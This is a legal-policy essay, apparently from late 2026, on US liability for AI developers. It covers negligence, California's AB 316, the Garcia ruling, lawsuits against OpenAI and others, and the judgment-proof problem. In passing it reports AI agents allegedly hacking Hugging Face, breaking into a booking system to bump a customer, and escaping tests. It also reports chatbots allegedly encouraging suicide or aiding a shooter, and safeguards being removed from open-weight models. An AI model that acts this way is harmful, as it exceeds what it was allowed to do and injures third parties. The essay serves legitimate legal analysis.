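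Criminal liability for an agent's hacking would also be hard to establish. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. An agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would need to find employees who directed the break-in, or at least knew of it and let it continue. Speakers at the October panel warned against presuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful, though they noted that recklessness is enough under some statutes. The Act also lets victims sue for their losses, but Congress excluded claims over negligently designed software, so a developer that was merely careless is unlikely to be liable under it.

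Some scholars would avoid the problem by treating an AI agent like an employee, whose employer is liable for torts committed on the job. Ramakrishnan objects that this rule applies only if the employee committed a tort, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to commit one.

### Blaming the machine

A developer might also argue that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

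Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), discusses the Moffatt case. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence.

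TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges would read the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) as keeping out any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on other defences and evidence. The final law lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault.

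The law therefore changes less than its supporters' language might suggest. The developer in the hospital case cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that no careful developer would have foreseen such behaviour, which was always the better argument. The committee acknowledged that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their claim.

AB 316 may matter more for users and for companies that build on other people's models. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If California law applied, neither the developer nor the user could argue in defense that the agent acted on its own, but the user could still argue that he had no reason to expect the hacking.

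### A user who sets out to do harm

In the ransomware case, the developer's lawyers would argue that the loss was caused by the criminal's decision, which was an intervening cause, meaning an act by someone else that comes between a defendant's carelessness and the injury. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's misuse frees the defendant from liability only if it was unforeseeable. That is hard for developers to argue because they have publicly acknowledged that criminals might misuse their models.

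Even when misuse was foreseeable, a judge can decide that the defendant owed no duty, because allowing such lawsuits would be bad policy. Ramakrishnan cites the rule that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold a driving licence, even though some unlicensed buyers will predictably cause crashes. Courts in different states have taken quite different views of gun makers' responsibility for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could split similarly over AI.

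If the judge lets the case go ahead, the hospital must show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonably weak. A successful attack doesn't prove this. Ramakrishnan quotes a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though the strongest safeguards took longer and more sophisticated attacks to defeat. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also watch for suspicious requests and suspend accounts, so the jury would look at whether it did.

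The hospital must then show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. If the criminal could have got equivalent ransomware from a rival's model, or bought it online, the developer can argue that its weak safeguards made no difference. In their example of misuse, van der Merwe and colleagues assume the attacker could not have succeeded without the model, or with a model that had reasonable safeguards. A real plaintiff would have to prove this, which will usually become harder as capable models spread.

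Ramakrishnan gives two examples to show why courts would refuse to make developers pay for all misuse. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. In the other, a model makes sending e-mail more efficient, and somebody uses it to spread malware. Both models worked as they should, and a developer that had to pay for such harms would have reason to make its models less useful to everyone else. The ransomware case is easier for the plaintiff because the criminal asked the model for harmful software and the model supplied it.

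Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is a poor fit for AI developers. Courts have mostly refused to apply it to people who make or sell dangerous things, reasoning that the danger lies in how buyers use them. They have taken this view of guns, and they seem unlikely to be stricter with software that has many peaceful uses.

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must first show that software is a product. No state's courts had clearly resolved this question when Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common answer appeared to be no, unless the software was part of a physical object. If a court accepts that a model is a product, the plaintiff must then show that it was defective. A design defect usually means either that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer or that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers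 expect. The hospital could argue that a model with better safeguards was a reasonable alternative. A claim for failure to warn would be nearly useless, since the criminal already knew that ransomware was dangerous and the hospital would never have seen the warning.

### What the Florida court held in Garcia

The most important ruling so far on whether an AI system is a product came from a federal trial court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot character based on *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, a service run by Character Technologies, and she alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicide.

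The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway let most of the claims proceed.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The defects Garcia alleged included the app's failure to verify users' ages and the lack of a proper way to report problems. Although the conversations allegedly caused the harm, Conway wrote that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Courts handling lawsuits over social media addiction had already drawn a similar line between a platform's design and its content.

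The judge also allowed the ordinary negligence claim, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app. She allowed a claim for failure to warn because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. But the judge dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because she did not consider its alleged conduct outrageous enough.

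The court kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component part, because the underlying model was first built at Google and Google had allegedly helped to integrate it into the app. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worried that this could make any company that licenses a model to another strictly liable for whatever the other company builds with it. The ruling doesn't require so broad a reading, because Garcia alleged that integrating the model had made the app defective and that Google had taken a substantial part in the integration, which a company that only licenses out a sound model could deny.

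The defendants also relied on the First Amendment. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman found this plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech whoever the speaker is. He also rejected the distinction between an app and its content, since nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. His first criticism is persuasive. His second has force when the alleged defect is that a model said something harmful, but is less persuasive for a missing age check or reporting button, which a court can assess without judging any particular sentence.

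Even if a model's output is speech, the Constitution would still allow some lawsuits over it. A First Amendment defence would be weakest if an agent had broken into a hospital's computers and the hospital sued, and stronger if a model had only explained how computer attacks work. Ransomware written by a model falls somewhere between the two, because code can express an idea and also do damage when somebody runs it.

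Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from many claims over content they host but somebody else provided. A developer whose own model writes ransomware would struggle to argue that somebody else provided it, although the developer could point out that the user asked for it. A break-in by an AI agent is even further from what Section 230 was written to protect.

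*Garcia* has limited authority as a precedent. One federal trial judge's view does not bind other courts, and defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's later order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2026), records that the parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The earlier ruling's reasoning also fits the hospital's case imperfectly, because Setzer was harmed while using the app himself, whereas the hospital was attacked by someone else using a model.

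### A modified open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy and alter the model, and the developer can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a user with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away, so a developer could hardly claim that their removal was unforeseeable.

The hospital could argue that publishing such a model was careless in itself, or that the developer should have tested what the model could do once its safeguards were gone. The developer would answer that publication also lets independent researchers examine the model, smaller companies build on it, and defenders find weaknesses in their own software. A jury would have to weigh these benefits against the extra danger. Ramakrishnan points out that the balance may shift towards publication once many models with similar skills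 are available.

Causation is harder to prove than in the subscription case because two people now stand between the developer and the hospital, one who removed the safeguards and one who committed the crime. Under AB 316, the developer may still argue that both were at fault. The hospital may also be unable to prove which model the attacker started from. Courts have occasionally handled a similar problem with market-share liability, which makes each maker of an indistinguishable product pay according to its share of sales. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) examines whether this and other existing doctrines are useful for AI. But market-share liability was designed for interchangeable products such as generic drugs, and AI models differ greatly in what they can do.

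Product liability would help the hospital even less. It mainly covers commercial sale and distribution, and the developer may have given the weights away. Makers are also generally not liable when someone substantially changes a product after its release, unless the change was foreseeable, and courts are reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component responsible for a defective final product. The hospital would have to persuade a court that the model was already defective when the developer published it because its safeguards were so easy to remove. A claim of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities faces both the objection about sellers and the common-usage problem, which grows as more companies publish capable models.

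The case against a developer is much stronger if its own choices made the harm likely. A jury might well find a developer negligent if its tests had shown that the model could run an attack on a hospital almost unaided once somebody removed the safeguards, and the developer published the weights anyway without considering a more limited release. But if a university carelessly modifies a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis, Ramakrishnan thinks no court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

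### How contracts move the cost

Many businesses buy access to developers' models and build their own products on them. Commercial software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability to the customer, often at the fees paid over some period. They may also require the customer to indemnify the supplier, which means paying the supplier's costs if an outsider sues over the customer's product.

Suppose a software firm pays an AI developer $200,000 a year and sells hospitals an assistant built on the developer's model. The assistant recommends a dangerous dose, a patient is badly hurt, and a court orders the developer to pay $5 million. If the contract requires the firm to indemnify the developer for such claims, the developer can demand the $5 million from the firm. But if the firm has only $1 million, the developer bears the other $4 million. If the contract also limits the developer's liability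 to one year's fees, the firm could recover at most $200,000 by suing the developer over its own lost business. Courts in many states refuse to enforce such limits for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

None of this binds the patient, who never agreed to the contract. The duty of care does not come from a contract, as van der Merwe and colleagues stress, so two companies cannot remove a stranger's right to sue by agreeing who will pay. But their agreement can weaken the developer's reason to be careful, because the indemnity makes the software firm pay for a flaw that it could not see and only the developer could fix. In theory the firm would then demand a safer model or a lower price, but a small customer has little bargaining power with one of a handful of frontier developers.

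If a developer's agent escapes from a test, the developer has no customer to whom it could pass the cost by contract. Terms of use that forbid crime may let a developer sue a criminal who breaks them, but the criminal is unlikely to be able to pay. The licence attached to published weights does not bind the hospital.

### How strong each case is

Scholars disagree more about what American law should be than about what it is. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil complains that current law requires victims to prove negligence and makes punitive damages hard to get, and he says other legal scholars dispute only minor points of that description. He wants strict liability for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and extend it, because he thinks strict liability would make developers withhold useful capabilities. Calo also expects negligence to be the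 main basis for liability, and believes negligence law can improve testing as it has improved computer security. Catherine Sharkey of New York University has proposed a products-liability framework for AI. In a forthcoming article that Ramakrishnan cites, she and Kenneth Abraham would instead apply different rules to different harms, including no liability for some. Lior thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share.

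Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is strongest for released models, because a developer afraid of liability might make its model refuse to tell a patient the safe dose of a common medicine. The objection is much weaker for badly isolated tests, so Weil's proposal is easier to defend there. Courts show little sign of adopting it in either case.

Under current law, patients injured in the escaped-agent case have a strong negligence claim, and it is stronger since the July breach because every developer has now seen what can happen. A business with purely financial losses has a much less certain claim. The outcome of the ransomware case is unsettled because courts have yet to decide how far a developer must protect strangers from its own users, and the result could vary by state. In the altered-model case, the hospital has a weak claim unless it can show that the developer knew of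 a specific and serious danger when it published the weights.

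## The lawsuits so far and what they changed

By early December 2026, bereaved families, state governments and nonprofit groups were suing AI developers in American courts. The families mostly want compensation. The states want penalties and safer products, and several states and nonprofits also want judges to stop companies from building more capable models. OpenAI is the defendant in most of these cases.

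### Deaths and shootings

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 over her son's suicide. The defendants raised a First Amendment defence but failed to get the case dismissed, Futurism reported, and they settled in January 2026 without announcing an amount. Other developers could learn that a judge may let such a claim proceed, but not how much a jury would make them pay.

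Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied the allegations and blamed any harm on Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. That defence will be hard to sustain if the Raines can show that OpenAI expected some distressed teenagers to talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

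Other families filed four wrongful-death suits in November 2025, claiming that ChatGPT was a flawed product. The claims have since spread beyond mental health. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, alleged that ChatGPT had planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and dismissed her symptoms before a fatal seizure. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT should not replace professional care and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that the chatbot caused her death, so her parents will have to prove it.

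The shooting cases are closer to the hospital ransomware example, because a user attacked strangers. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026 for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She alleges that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built the chatbot to alert someone who could call the police (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Ikner has pleaded not guilty. A survivor filed another federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

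OpenAI has raised most of the defences that scholars expected. It told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi has also had to answer a free-speech defence. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

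Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. This is a serious objection, since plenty of students want to know when the student union is busy. The objection is weaker when applied to another answer in the complaint, in which ChatGPT allegedly said that even two or three child victims would bring a shooting more attention.

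OpenAI will find it harder to deny foresight in the cases from Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed her account for violent content in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and she had opened a second one. Victims' families, a school district and the provincial government are suing in California. The province mainly claims that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police. OpenAI says the conversations did not show the imminent and credible risk it required for a referral, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

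Knowing about a danger does not always create a duty to warn others. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI would need the court to extend this duty to a new kind of defendant and a vaguer threat, since Van Rootselaar had reportedly discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall, not her school.

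### State governments and the Federal Trade Commission

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

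On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a much broader temporary order, which would forbid OpenAI to develop any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or using the chatbot to prolong conversations, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Uthmeier argued that OpenAI could hardly object, because Sam Altman had publicly called for a slowdown. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that safety policies should apply to the whole industry. The court had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

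In mid-October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. They are seeking financial penalties, damages and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values (The Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). OpenAI pointed to its protections for children and said a review of its models had found nothing close to the July breach (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

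A state suing over deception usually has to prove only that OpenAI misled the public. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of Joshi's case. But a developer can avoid liability for deception by describing a danger honestly, even if it continues to create that danger. The nuisance claims do not have this weakness, but they require the states to show that the danger itself is unreasonable.

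California has concentrated on the Hugging Face breach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. He said that developers must prevent cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That position covers an agent that escapes from a test, which product liability probably does not. California had sued OpenAI by 16 November, and the company complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

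The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports at the end of September indicated the commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. A commission official confirmed to Reuters that the investigation covered the industry. The commission normally keeps such investigations confidential and can close them without accusing anyone. Lina Khan's theory of "unfair or deceptive" practices is one possible basis for a case.

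### What changed in the products

Developers changed their chatbots several times while these cases were pending. The table lists the main changes, the lawsuits that preceded them, and other likely causes.

| Change | Earlier lawsuit | Other pressure or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide helpline, October 2024 | Garcia's, the same week | News coverage of her son's death |
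| OpenAI introduces parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines', a month earlier | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing that month |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Garcia's, a year earlier | The same inquiry and hearing, and a new California law on companion chatbots |
| OpenAI removes the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Four wrongful-death suits, three months earlier | Newer models were available |
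| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida's, two months earlier | Meta's settlement with nearly every state that month |

Judging by timing, the helpline messages and the parental controls are the changes most likely to have resulted from lawsuits. Both came soon after a lawsuit and addressed something the parents had complained about. But companies rarely design and test a major feature in five weeks, so OpenAI had probably started work on parental controls before the Raines sued. Their case may have led OpenAI to launch them sooner.

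Litigation is a less convincing explanation for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. Garcia had sued a year before the company announced the ban, whereas two senators introduced a bill to keep minors off AI companions the day before. Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. That explanation is weak evidence, because a company being sued has a reason not to credit the plaintiff, but the timing supports it.

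These pressures also affected one another. Garcia (2025) attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss as exhibits to her Senate testimony in September 2025. Her lawsuit gave senators and journalists a detailed account of what the chatbot had said to her son, which may have contributed to the ban. The order of events cannot show how much each pressure contributed.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to improve how it refers threats to the police and detects people who return after a ban. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* describes Canadian officials demanding changes after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account. Press and government pressure are more likely than lawsuits to have prompted these promises.

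Of all the changes, the September pause in training is the hardest to attribute to litigation. OpenAI announced it on a Friday, and Florida did not ask for its order until the following Monday. The state had already sued in June, but that lawsuit was mainly about misleading claims and harm to users. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, which is a more obvious reason to pause training.

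Meta's settlement is the clearest evidence that lawsuits can change a technology company's products, because its terms required the changes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over social media addiction. The case was not about AI, but Meta also develops frontier AI, and the states suing OpenAI are likewise using consumer protection law to seek safer products for children.

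Product changes do not always make users safer. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, according to the Associated Press. A change may also come too late. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Wan used, from ChatGPT the day after her estimated death.

Lawsuits can also expose information that a company wants to keep private. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT onto the public record, rejecting OpenAI's request to keep them sealed. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that she allowed some redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. Other developers can learn from these records which warning signs OpenAI noticed and how it responded. Garcia's settlement, by contrast, ended her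 case before the evidence could come out at trial.

### Suits to stop development

The compensation cases concern identifiable people who have already been hurt. They show that existing law has some force against chatbots and that companies will change features while they are being sued. But adding a helpline message costs very little compared with delaying a new model by six months. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a developer would take an expensive precaution for fear of a lawsuit over a disaster that had not happened.

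Two groups of nonprofits are asking judges to act before such a disaster. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission and requiring the company to change what LASST calls unsafe development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

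LASST was not a victim of the attack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he wanted "somebody" to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Hugging Face's decision weakens the argument that lawsuits will deter developers. Liability deters fully only if a lawsuit follows every harm, and Hugging Face chose not to sue even though it knew who had attacked it. As the most obvious plaintiff, it may have had good business reasons not to sue, since AI developers use its platform and Nvidia sells them chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants existing law applied to AI.

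The nonprofit, LASST, relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff ask a judge to stop a business practice that breaks another law, in this case the state's computer crime statute. LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused somebody else to, and cites AB 316 to prevent the company from blaming its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). AB 316 does not remove the need to prove knowledge, so LASST will struggle if OpenAI's staff learned of the attack only afterwards.

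Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must also have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources to explain the breach to regulators and the public. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the spending is not just for the lawsuit. That gives LASST a reasonable argument, although a judge could decide that publicising AI dangers was already its normal work.

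On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in the same court. They want the court to immediately ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also rely on the unfair competition law, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by knowingly building systems they cannot control. Like LASST, they say they have had to divert resources (National Herald, *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*). Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters.

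A court can forbid conduct that threatens harm before anyone is hurt, but it needs evidence that the threat is real and that the order would reduce it. The four groups rely heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That estimate is striking evidence that the danger is serious, but it does not measure how much of the danger would come from any one company's next model, which is what the order would forbid. The July breach is more concrete, but it most directly proves that OpenAI isolated a test badly. A judge who accepted that evidence might order better isolation and still allow training to continue.

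The nuisance claim has some precedent. In 2017, a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The four groups also accuse companies of knowingly creating a danger. But the paint was already on people's walls and doctors understood what it did to children, while much of the danger in the AI case would come from models that do not exist yet.

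Two earlier suits asked federal courts to restrict OpenAI, and neither stopped its work. In 2023, anonymous plaintiffs sought a freeze on commercial access to its products and on further development until it had set up independent oversight and other safeguards, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. A Hawaii resident later asked another court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, as the plaintiff recounts in TodayHeadline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The five developers will probably make a similar argument in California, where judges can decline to apply the unfair competition law when a case would require them to decide complex economic policy.

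LASST's narrower request would be easier for a judge to grant and enforce. Unauthorised access is already illegal, and a court can tell whether it has happened. To enforce a ban on "more capable" models, a judge would need a way to measure capability and would have to decide whether a model that is better at medicine but no better at hacking breaks the order. Florida's proposal would require somebody to approve each new OpenAI model, so the court would have to choose that person or supervise the choice.

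If Florida or the four nonprofits won, they would establish that courts can use existing law to address catastrophic risks before anyone is hurt. Private incentives could still be insufficient, because the developers would be obeying a court order about what they may build. An order in Florida's favor would in practice create an approval process like the one David Sacks opposes, run by a judge with no technical staff and binding only one company.

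## Harms larger than the company can pay for

A plaintiff who wins can collect only what the defendant has. The second of the five premises is that a developer could pay for the harm it causes, so that the threat of a lawsuit is as large as the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a person or company judgment-proof if they could not pay a court award in full, however much they own. In his simplest example, someone with $30,000 has no more reason to prevent an accident that does $100,000 of harm than one that does $30,000 of harm, because either would take everything they own.

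### A developer with $1 billion

The developer in the earlier example was about to run a test that could do $10 billion of damage. If it expected to pay for all of the damage, it spent $200 million on safety. Suppose now that it owns only $1 billion. Its expected payment is then the probability of an accident multiplied by $1 billion. (Like Shavell's model, the figures ignore the way safety spending itself reduces what is left for victims.)

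| Safety spending | Probability of accident | Expected payment | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100m | $100m |
| $50m | 6% | $60m | $110m |
| $200m | 3% | $30m | $230m |
| $600m | 2.5% | $25m | $625m |

A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it causes minimizes its own costs by spending nothing on safety. The probability of an accident is then 10%, compared with 3% for a developer that pays in full, and the expected cost to everyone is $1 billion instead of $500 million. Negligence law does not change the result, because due care would cost the developer $200 million, which is more than the $100 million it would expect carelessness to cost it.

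A richer developer would spend more, and how much more depends on the rule.

| What the developer could pay | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $1.25bn | $0 | $0 |
| $1.25bn to $2.5bn | $50m | $50m |
| $2.5bn to $5bn | $50m | $200m |
| More than $5bn | $200m | $200m |

Shavell proved that this pattern is general. Under strict liability, a company with few enough assets takes no care, and above that point its care grows with its wealth. Under negligence, a company starts taking proper care at a lower level of wealth than under strict liability, for the same reason that unpaid claims weaken negligence less. The example makes strict liability look more effective than it is, because the developer has only four levels of spending to choose from. If it could choose any level, it would spend less than the best amount whenever it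 owned less than $10 billion.

A judgment-proof company also does too much of a dangerous activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The developer's test was worth $350 million to the developer, which would have cancelled it under strict liability if it could pay for the harm in full. With only $1 billion, the developer runs the test without any safety spending and expects to gain $250 million, while the expected loss to society is $650 million.

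Insurance could in principle fix this. If an insurer could check the developer's precautions and charged a fair price for $10 billion of cover, a developer that bought the policy would spend $200 million on safety and pay a premium of $300 million. That is the right amount of care, but it would cost the developer $500 million, compared with $100 million if it went uninsured. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the developer would not have to pay for without insurance. Shavell concludes that a company indifferent to risk would not buy such a policy, and that a risk-averse one would buy it only if it was rich enough.

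### Evidence from polluters and oil producers

Two studies of American industry tested whether companies behave this way. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) examined *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had previously held parents liable more readily than others, so the decision gave new protection to some parents and changed little for the rest. Akey and Appel compared the two groups' plants before and after the decision. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, seemingly because the plants invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, not because they produced more.

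The effect is modest, and companies report these emissions themselves. But the parents cut back on precautions even though they were shielded from only part of one kind of cost. The result also matters for how AI developers organise themselves, because a developer could put its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary with few assets. Victims could then normally reach the parent's money only by proving that the parent had itself done something wrong or had abused the separation between the two companies.

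Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the opposite change. Oil and gas producers in Texas are supposed to clean up their sites, but if a producer goes bankrupt, the state has to do it. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring producers to post a bond or a similar guarantee, so that somebody would pay even if the producer could not. The state applied the rule to each producer when its permit came up for renewal, so the order in which producers had to comply was close to random.

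About 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most of them were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average. Pollution problems, including those linked to contaminated groundwater, fell sharply.

This is good evidence that judgment-proof companies take too many risks, and that they take fewer when someone makes sure they can pay. Texas had thousands of oil producers and long experience of what badly run wells cost, so bond issuers could judge which producers were dangerous. But nobody has comparable experience of frontier AI accidents, and most frontier developers are far richer than a small oil producer.

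### What Anthropic could pay

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, doubts that even a very rich developer has good incentives to prevent a catastrophe. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes his example of a criminal who uses an Anthropic model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. Lawsuits for the full amount would take the company far beyond insolvency, so Ball sees little incentive for it to avoid such an attack.

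Anthropic's value has risen a good deal since. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The first trade, at $111.50, implied a value of about $2 trillion, and the price then fell to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

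The next table shows how much of a loss the company could pay at each of these values. It covers Ball's cyberattack and two real disasters that Lawfare uses for comparison, Hurricane Katrina and the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States.

| Loss | At Ball's $800bn | At $1.5tn (offer price) | At $2tn (first trade) | From about $239bn in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125bn (Katrina) | All | All | All | All |
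| $5tn (Ball's cyberattack) | 16% | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| $16tn (Covid-19) | 5% | 9% | 13% | 1.5% |

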